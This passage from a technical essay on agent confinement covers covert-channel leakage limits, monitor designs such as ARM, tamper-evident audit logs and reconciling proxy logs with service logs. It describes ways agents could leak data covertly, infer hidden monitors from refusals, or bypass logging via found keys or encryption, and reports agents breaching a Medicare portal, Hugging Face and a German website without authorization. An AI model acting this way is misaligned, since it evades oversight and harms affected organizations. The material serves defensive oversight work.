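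To block legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into them. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the service could refuse the job if the amount was wrong. The supervisor would have to enforce the customer's specifications for covert channels, perhaps by slowing the program down. It would also have to block every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all, even in a moderately complex system.

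Because enforcement could require substantial resources, Lampson suggested that customers who could accept some leakage instead limit how much information the channels can carry. Restricting the form of the bill, for instance, might reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

Silverlock's finance agent is restricted in this way, since it can post only a status and numerical totals, but it still supplies the totals itself. Full masking would require a trusted program to calculate them from the ledgers, leaving the agent nothing to choose. Agents are useful largely because they choose what to write and do, so most operators will have to limit the leak rather than eliminate it.

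### Why checking each access is not enough

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way, and so does a proxy. A policy is a condition on Π, the set of all the ways a program might run. The monitor sees only the run in front of it, so it can enforce a policy P only if P has this form:

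P(Π): for every run σ in Π, P̂(σ) is true

Here P̂ is a test that considers one run by itself. Access control has this form, because a run is acceptable if it contains no forbidden operation. A policy about what outsiders can infer does not have this form. In the medical example, to tell whether the booking reveals the diagnosis, the monitor would have to compare it with the booking the agent would have made for a patient with a different record, and that run never happened.

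A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids all messages after the program has read a file. This rule also blocks harmless messages, such as an e-mail sent after the program reads a public manual. The Trust Ratchet applies the same idea more selectively, but Silverlock states that it "does not prove that every permitted output is safe".

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen (1999) recalls proving that an experimental security kernel satisfied a standard mathematical model of access to classified data. The kernel's designer then explained how a process with secret data could still signal to a less trusted one through a resource they shared. The proof was correct, but the model didn't cover that kind of signal.

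### Limits on the rate of leakage

The US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, gives guidance on tolerable leak rates. The table applies the guidance's three thresholds to a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) record.

| Rate | Guidance | Time to leak the record at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high", since many computer terminals ran at about this speed | 80 seconds |
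| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should, where possible, be able to record the use of anything faster | About 22 hours 13 minutes |

The guidance allows some leakage because slowing a covert channel often slows the system for legitimate users. But limiting the rate doesn't limit the total leaked unless the session also ends. At one bit per second, an agent that ran for eight hours could leak 3,600 bytes.

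These numbers were guidelines, but from class B2 upwards the Orange Book did require developers to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. Class B2 covered only storage channels. Class B3 added timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods.

Later researchers were mostly critical of the thresholds. Millen pointed out that the 100 bits per second figure came from the teletype era, and that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. Yet even a channel of one bit per second would leak a 512-bit encryption key in less than nine minutes.

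In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) doubted that many security officers worry about how fast data leaks rather than whether it leaks. In their example, a channel answers the same yes-or-no question about every 17 minutes and is wrong a quarter of the time, but an attacker could be 99% sure of the answer after about five hours.

They did accept slow channels in a few cases, such as when the data will soon stop being secret. They would also tolerate most channels on a system that certainly contains no malicious programs, but to be certain, the operator would have to review all the software and allow no compilers or command interpreters, since these can create unreviewed code. An agent that writes and runs its own code fails that condition.

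Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, criticized the way researchers measured the threat. The usual measure is capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information:

C = max (H(X) − H(X|Y)) / E(T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the sender will transmit, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the receiver gets the signal, and E(T) is the average time per signal. The maximum is over how often the sender uses each signal. A defender can reduce capacity by adding noise or delay, but either may also slow honest users.

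However, capacity describes long messages. Moskowitz and Kang imagined a channel in which each bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero, but the first four bits arrive within 15 units of time. They proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity, to state how long a leaked message the organization would tolerate, how accurate it could be, and how quickly it could leak.

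A small leak can also do a lot of harm if the sender chooses it well. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, observes that a single bit may be enough to disclose whether someone has a particular diagnosis. A limit on leaked information therefore limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic, meaning that it doesn't select the most damaging fact.
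- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on such a fact.
- The channel can carry less information than the most damaging fact contains.

This is a theoretical argument without experiments. For an agent that leaks by accident, the first condition holds and the Orange Book's arithmetic is a fair guide, but it is a poor guide for the disloyal agents that AI control researchers plan for. Schroeder de Witt also expects the problem to grow as agents become more capable, since planning and coordination make them both more useful and better at choosing what to leak.

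American government standards no longer set a fixed threshold. NIST's current control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, calls for organizations to identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum rates. NIST doesn't include this control in its baseline for any risk level. An optional addition to the control, quoted in Tenable's *Maximum Bandwidth*, lets each organization choose its own limit.

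### What the proxy can and cannot limit

Rate limits protect short secrets least, and most credentials are short. A credential-brokering proxy never gives the agent the credentials, so the agent can't leak them through any channel, however fast or well hidden.

The data that the agent is allowed to read has no such protection. A proxy that decrypts requests can still reduce the exposure by restricting:

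- destinations, including which account at a service receives the data;
- the form of a request, such as its method, path, fields and permitted values;
- the size of each request and of each field within it;
- the rate of requests and their total number.

After files left Claude Cowork through a permitted domain, Anthropic added a proxy that also verifies the account by checking whether a request belongs to the agent's own session. The proxy runs inside the agent's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

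Limits on the size and number of requests are easy to enforce but may still let a lot of data out. ARM, the monitor Chinaei built, allows at most 100 calls to any one tool in a session and 100 characters in a free-text field such as a comment. An agent could therefore send up to 10,000 characters per session through one such field, or about ten of the 1,000-byte records above.

A proxy can't determine from one well-formed request whether the wording of a comment depends on a confidential file the agent has read. It also can't determine what the recipient will do with the information. A record of what the agent has read helps the proxy apply stricter rules, but nobody can reliably trace how that reading affected what the language model wrote. Chinaei accepts this limit and doesn't claim that ARM blocks every leak through timing or inference.

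### What a refusal reveals

Even a blocked request can convey information. Suppose an agent asks for a protected salary record and the monitor refuses. The agent gets no data, but it may learn that the record exists, and an explanation of the refusal may reveal what kind of information the record contains. Chinaei uses the term "causality laundering" for a leak that meets four conditions:

1. The monitor refuses an action.
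2. A later action has an effect that someone can observe.
3. No data returned by a tool connects the two actions.
4. The refusal influenced the later action, which would otherwise have been different.

Systems that track only returned data miss this kind of leak because of the third condition. The fourth is also difficult because the monitor would again have to determine what the agent would have done in a run that never happened.

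ARM uses the order of events as a substitute. It adds each refused action to its graph of calls and data, and links the refusal to the next tool call. If a chain of links leads from a refusal to a call, ARM refuses that call too. Chinaei acknowledges that this will block some harmless calls and miss influence that appears later. Taken literally, the rule would also link the second refusal to the call after it, and so on, so one refusal could block everything the agent tried for the rest of the session. The paper doesn't explain how the agent would recover.

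To test the design, Chinaei compared ARM with a version that differed only in how it tracked the origins of data. The simpler version checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session. Each of three handwritten scenarios tested one of ARM's additional features:

- tracking the influence of a refusal;
- tracing untrusted data through a tool that had rewritten it;
- separating the trusted and untrusted fields of a single record.

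ARM blocked the final step in all three scenarios, and the simpler version blocked none. In each scenario, ARM's median checking time over 100 runs was under a millisecond, but this applies to sessions with only tens of tool calls.

Only one scenario involved a refusal, and Chinaei designed it so that ARM's extra feature would determine the outcome. The refusal came from a fixed rule about file paths that applies whether or not the file exists, so it revealed the rule but nothing about the file. The test is evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't measure how much refusals reveal in practice. Chinaei also cites an experiment in which agents worked out from blocked actions alone that a hidden monitor was watching them.

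A proxy can make its refusals less revealing by deciding from its rules alone, before it contacts the service. The agent then learns at most what the rules are. The proxy can also give the same reply for a missing record as for a forbidden one, and give the full explanation only to the operator.

But a vague refusal may lead the agent to keep retrying or give up on a task it could have finished another way. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore explains why it blocked an action and suggests what to avoid. In one example, it tells the agent not to e-mail outsiders because the message depends on both sensitive and untrusted data. The agent had already received that data, so the explanation probably reveals little. It would be riskier to explain why a record is off limits if the agent has never seen it.

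### Whether leftover leakage disqualifies the proxy

Anderson's three requirements don't cover what permitted accesses reveal, so it is debatable whether a proxy that meets all three but still leaks information is a reference monitor.

Proctor and Neumann, writing about secure systems in general, wanted most installations to avoid covert channels completely and objected to using standards as an excuse for unnecessary flaws. They proposed building systems from processors that each handle only one level of secrecy. According to Millen, nobody built their design for sharing data from a disk without covert channels, probably because potential sponsors preferred to believe it couldn't be done.

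Moskowitz and Kang considered it impossible to eliminate leakage completely from practical high-assurance systems. For example, a reliable database has to confirm that it has received an update, and the timing of the confirmation can convey information. If any leakage disqualified a reference monitor, very few useful systems would contain one.

The Orange Book supports treating the two questions separately. The Department of Defense listed Anderson's three properties as the reference monitor requirements for class B3 and put covert channel analysis under its own heading, starting at class B2. A class B3 system had to satisfy both. NIST also has separate controls for reference monitors and covert channels.

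Schneider's result is the best reason to separate whether the proxy is a reference monitor from whether it prevents leaks. If a monitor that only watches programs run can't exactly enforce a policy on what outsiders may infer, a definition that required this would exclude reference monitors in general. The proxy can therefore still qualify if some information leaks, but the operator can't claim that it keeps everything the agent reads confidential. If leaking a single fact could do serious harm, the operator should apply Proctor and Neumann's stricter standard and either keep that fact from the agent or cut off the agent's contact with outsiders before the agent reads it.

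## What the proxy's logs can show overseers

A proxy can record the requests it handles, even though it can't prevent every leak or misuse. Overseers, such as a company's security team or an outside investigator, can use that record to work out what an agent did and whom it affected.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Silverlock argues that a model's account of its actions can add to the evidence but can't replace records from the controls around the model, since an attacker can influence the account through the same text that influenced the action. For example, if planted text leads a coding agent to delete a branch, the agent may leave out the deletion when the engineer asks what happened, perhaps because the planted text told it to.

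The proxy itself logs the requests it handles, so its logs contain what the agent actually sent. They can also include requests that the proxy refused. But if the proxy can edit old entries, an attacker who takes over the proxy can edit them too.

Silverlock recommends that each log entry state whether the action read, created, updated or deleted something, and how much data it touched. A list of hosts and times wouldn't distinguish reading an issue from deleting a branch, and reading 10,000 records is a different problem from changing them. Each entry should also identify the task and the person the agent was acting for, so that an investigator can look up everything one agent did or everything any agent did on one person's behalf.

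### Four designs for the record

Hartman's broker, Cloudflare's access model and Anthropic's Managed Agents each include a log. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, February 2026), which is unrelated to Chinaei's ARM, is a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run. It requires a different kind of record, a signed receipt for every action, including those the software refuses or postpones.

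| Design | What writes the record | What an entry holds | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman's audit trail | The broker | Agent, service, action, permission, decision, approver, hash of the request | Write-once storage outside the broker's control; hash chain |
| Silverlock's activity log | The harness, the network controls and the systems that manage identity and permissions | Task, person, agent, operation, scope, decision, outcome | Append-only; the storage system must supply any evidence of tampering |
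| Anthropic's session log | The harness | Model calls, tool calls and results | Append-only, outside the harness and sandbox |
| Errico's receipts | The software that checks the action | Action and its details, earlier context, identities, decision and reason, outcome | A digital signature on each receipt |

Hartman sets the strictest rules for protecting the log. Neither the part of the broker that decides on requests nor the part that delivers credentials may change or delete an entry, and the broker issues no credentials while the log is unavailable. An attacker therefore can't disable the log and then get new credentials. However, an agent that already has a token can keep using it until it expires.

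Hartman's example log entry records that an agent had permission to write to Slack channels, but not which channel it used. The channel's name appears only in the original request, and the log stores only a hash of that request, so an investigator could identify the channel only if the operator had also kept the requests. The example also has no field for whether the action succeeded.

Silverlock's entries are more informative because they include the scope the agent requested, the scope the request actually covered, the outcome and, where the service reports it, the amount of data transferred. In the finance example, the log would record the ledger accesses as reads and include both blocked attempts to reach the support service.

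Anthropic describes its session log mainly as a way to recover from failures. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also reread earlier events that no longer fit in its context. This makes the log a full account of a session, but the harness writes it, so a faulty or compromised harness could omit or invent events. Anthropic's description includes no way to detect altered entries. An altered log could mislead the agent as well as an investigator, because the agent relies on it to continue its work.

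Errico's receipts are easier to check independently. The software signs each one with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm, without contacting the system, that nobody has changed the receipt since. But signatures can't show that a receipt is missing. A later receipt from the same session might expose the gap, since each includes the session's earlier actions. The last receipts of a session, however, could go missing undetected. Linking stored receipts would help, and Errico lists this as future research.

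### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. With a standard method such as SHA-256, even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different pieces of data produce the same one. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

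hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. In a toy version, each kind of action has a number and the starting hash is 0. To get the next hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the action's number and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issue | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Delete branch | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
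| Post comment | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

Now suppose someone changes the second entry to "read branch", which has the number 20. Its hash should now be 04, and the third entry's should be 58. The log still contains 29 and 33, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the change. Removing the second entry would also break the chain. (The toy method would be easy to cheat, which is why real systems use something like SHA-256.)

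A hash chain by itself can't detect the following:

- A complete rewrite. Someone who can replace every later hash can store 12, 04 and 58, which form a valid chain.
- A missing end. If someone removes the last entry, the remaining hashes, 12 and 29, are still correct.
- An action that never entered the log.
- An entry that was false from the start.

Write-once storage makes a log harder to rewrite or shorten. The operator can also regularly send the latest hash to an outside auditor. If the auditor already had hash 33, neither the rewritten log nor the shortened one would match it. Neither measure helps with missing or false entries. Hartman accepts that an attacker who controls both the broker and the audit trail could still defeat the design.

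Hartman's draft is inconsistent about the hash chain. The detailed design relies on it to verify the log, but the feature list includes it only in the most advanced of three tiers. A basic broker could therefore follow the draft with an append-only log that has no hash chain.

### What the log misses

The proxy's log omits anything that bypasses the proxy, and if it covers only the credentials the proxy attaches, it also omits requests made with credentials the agent got elsewhere. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that during training and evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system in the Australian state of Victoria. A log of brokered credentials would have had no entry for that key, so to capture its use, the proxy would have had to record every outgoing request, whether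 or not it attached a credential.

A monitor in the core of the operating system can record activity that never reaches a proxy. Errico recommends one as a backstop but warns that it records low-level events without their meaning. It might record a network connection, for example, but not that the agent was e-mailing customer data.

An agent can encrypt a file before putting it in a request, which hides the file's contents even from a proxy that decrypts web traffic. Silverlock recommends that operators state where their records are incomplete, including any times when logging failed. Without that information, an investigator can't tell whether an hour with no entries had no activity or wasn't recorded.

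Log entries that look harmless individually may also form a harmful sequence. In one of Errico's examples, an agent reads a table of customers and then e-mails the results to an outside partner. A reviewer can connect the two entries if they carry the same session identifier. Proving that the e-mail contains the customer data is harder if the model has summarized or paraphrased the data.

Intent is harder still to record. If the application gives the proxy the user's original request, Errico suggests measuring how far each action has drifted from it:

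d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

The function "embed" turns the user's request, r₀, and the latest action, aₙ, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The cosine between the two lists is close to 1 when the meanings are similar, so a small d means the action looks relevant. If a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting, d should be low for looking up the client and higher for opening confidential strategy documents.

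The score could help reviewers decide which entries to read first, but Errico reports no tests of it and says each operator must find a threshold by experiment. It may also miss serious errors, since sending the right report to the wrong person would look very similar to what the user asked for. Errico leaves open whether anyone can build a reliable detector of intent, or whether some attacks will always look like legitimate work.

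### Comparing the proxy's log with the services' logs

If an agent bypasses the proxy, the service it reaches may still have a record of the call, so Hartman wants operators to compare the service's log with the proxy's. For a GitHub account that only the proxy should use, the operator would match each call in GitHub's log to an entry in the proxy's log and investigate any call without a match.

A call that appears only in GitHub's log suggests that an agent bypassed the proxy or that someone stole the credential. An entry that appears only in the proxy's log may mean that the request failed on the way, that GitHub doesn't log that kind of request, or that the entry is false. Comparing the two logs is probably the best check on the proxy, because an attacker who took over the proxy usually couldn't edit GitHub's records. The comparison is even more useful with short-lived tokens, since GitHub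 may have the only independent record of how the agent used them.

The comparison works only if the service keeps detailed logs and shares them. It works badly when people and agents share an account, because an engineer's ordinary work would look like a bypass. The proxy also replaces the agent's identity with the stored credential, so the service's log may identify only the account, and the operator would then have to match calls by time and type.

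Hartman proposes a longer-term fix in which services accept the broker's own tokens. Each token would carry a unique number, the agent's identity and a hash of the original request. If services logged those details, the operator could match calls exactly. Services would first have to adopt the new token format, so most operators would have to use approximate matching for now. Either method detects a bypass only after it has happened.

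### Whether overseers need the model's reasoning

A log can show that an agent tried to open a confidential file, but not why. The agent may have made a mistake, followed planted text or intended harm. Each calls for a different response, so investigators have good reason to want the model's reasoning as well. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats investigating incidents as part of oversight, along with audits before deployment and monitoring during use.

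However, an agent's visible reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An innocent-looking or missing explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent meant no harm.

Overseers don't need an agent's reasoning to establish what it sent, but they will often need it to form a view about the agent's motive. Hartman likewise keeps an agent's stated justification for investigators to use. Investigators should treat reasoning as a source of leads and check it against records that the agent couldn't write.

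### Privacy

Detailed logs create risks because they may contain information about employees, customers and other organizations. Silverlock argues that useful logging doesn't require keeping every prompt, response and piece of reasoning. The organization has to decide how much to keep, for how long, and who may read it.

Errico's receipts are harder to reconcile with this advice. They must contain each action's parameters and the session's accumulated context, which for an e-mail could include the full message and the user's original request. Write-once storage makes this worse because nobody can easily remove personal data from it later.

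One compromise is to store sensitive content separately and put only its hash in the permanent log, as Hartman does with requests. The operator could then delete the content without breaking the chain. But unless the system mixes a secret value into the hash, someone who suspects that an entry contains a particular name or diagnosis can hash that guess and compare the result with the log.

### Recording and reviewing

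Errico writes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls per minute. At 200 a minute, one agent would produce 96,000 log entries in eight hours. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person about 267 hours, so software has to select which ones people review. Refusals, uses of decoy credentials and calls missing from the proxy's log are good candidates. Errico recommends sending records to security monitoring systems within seconds.

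AI companies have struggled to detect incidents involving their own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, as Fortune (2026) reported. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* notes that Anthropic found its own incidents by manually auditing old test runs rather than through automated detection.

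The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal is the clearest example of a record that nobody read in time. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to Gibson, OpenAI intended the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them. It got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which is run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

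*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from e-mails and text messages released in parliament. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) gives the date the public learned of the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
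| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

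OpenAI says it identified the breach in mid-August, which fits the documents. It found the breach during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the company evidently had records of the agent's activity but hadn't recognized the breach in them before then.

OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, a delay that had nothing to do with logging. It sent the message to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox.

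The message was also wrong or incomplete about credentials. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed them, but the company's later statement, which Gibson quotes, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the first message might not have replaced its credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

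A credential-brokering proxy would have had no credential to attach in this case, because the agent got in without an account or password. If the proxy had recorded all outgoing requests, its log could have contained the agent's commands to the portal. Someone would still have had to notice them and call the agency.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so a breach recorded in a log that nobody has read doesn't start either one. If both periods had applied to OpenAI and started on 12 August, New York's would have ended on 15 August and California's on 27 August, both well before the e-mail to Services Australia.

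The two laws are only a benchmark here, because they require reports to state officials rather than to the organization whose system the agent entered. California's definition of a critical safety incident also centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach might not have qualified.

Reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't ensure that the public finds out. OpenAI filed a report with European Union regulators after a group of its agents took over a German website, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). But Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that some employees had known about it for weeks.

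The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A company's coding agent would usually not count as high-risk, though developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately document and report serious incidents.

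Six months of logs would have been enough to find the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented within 54 days, but not the January incident that Anthropic found only in August.
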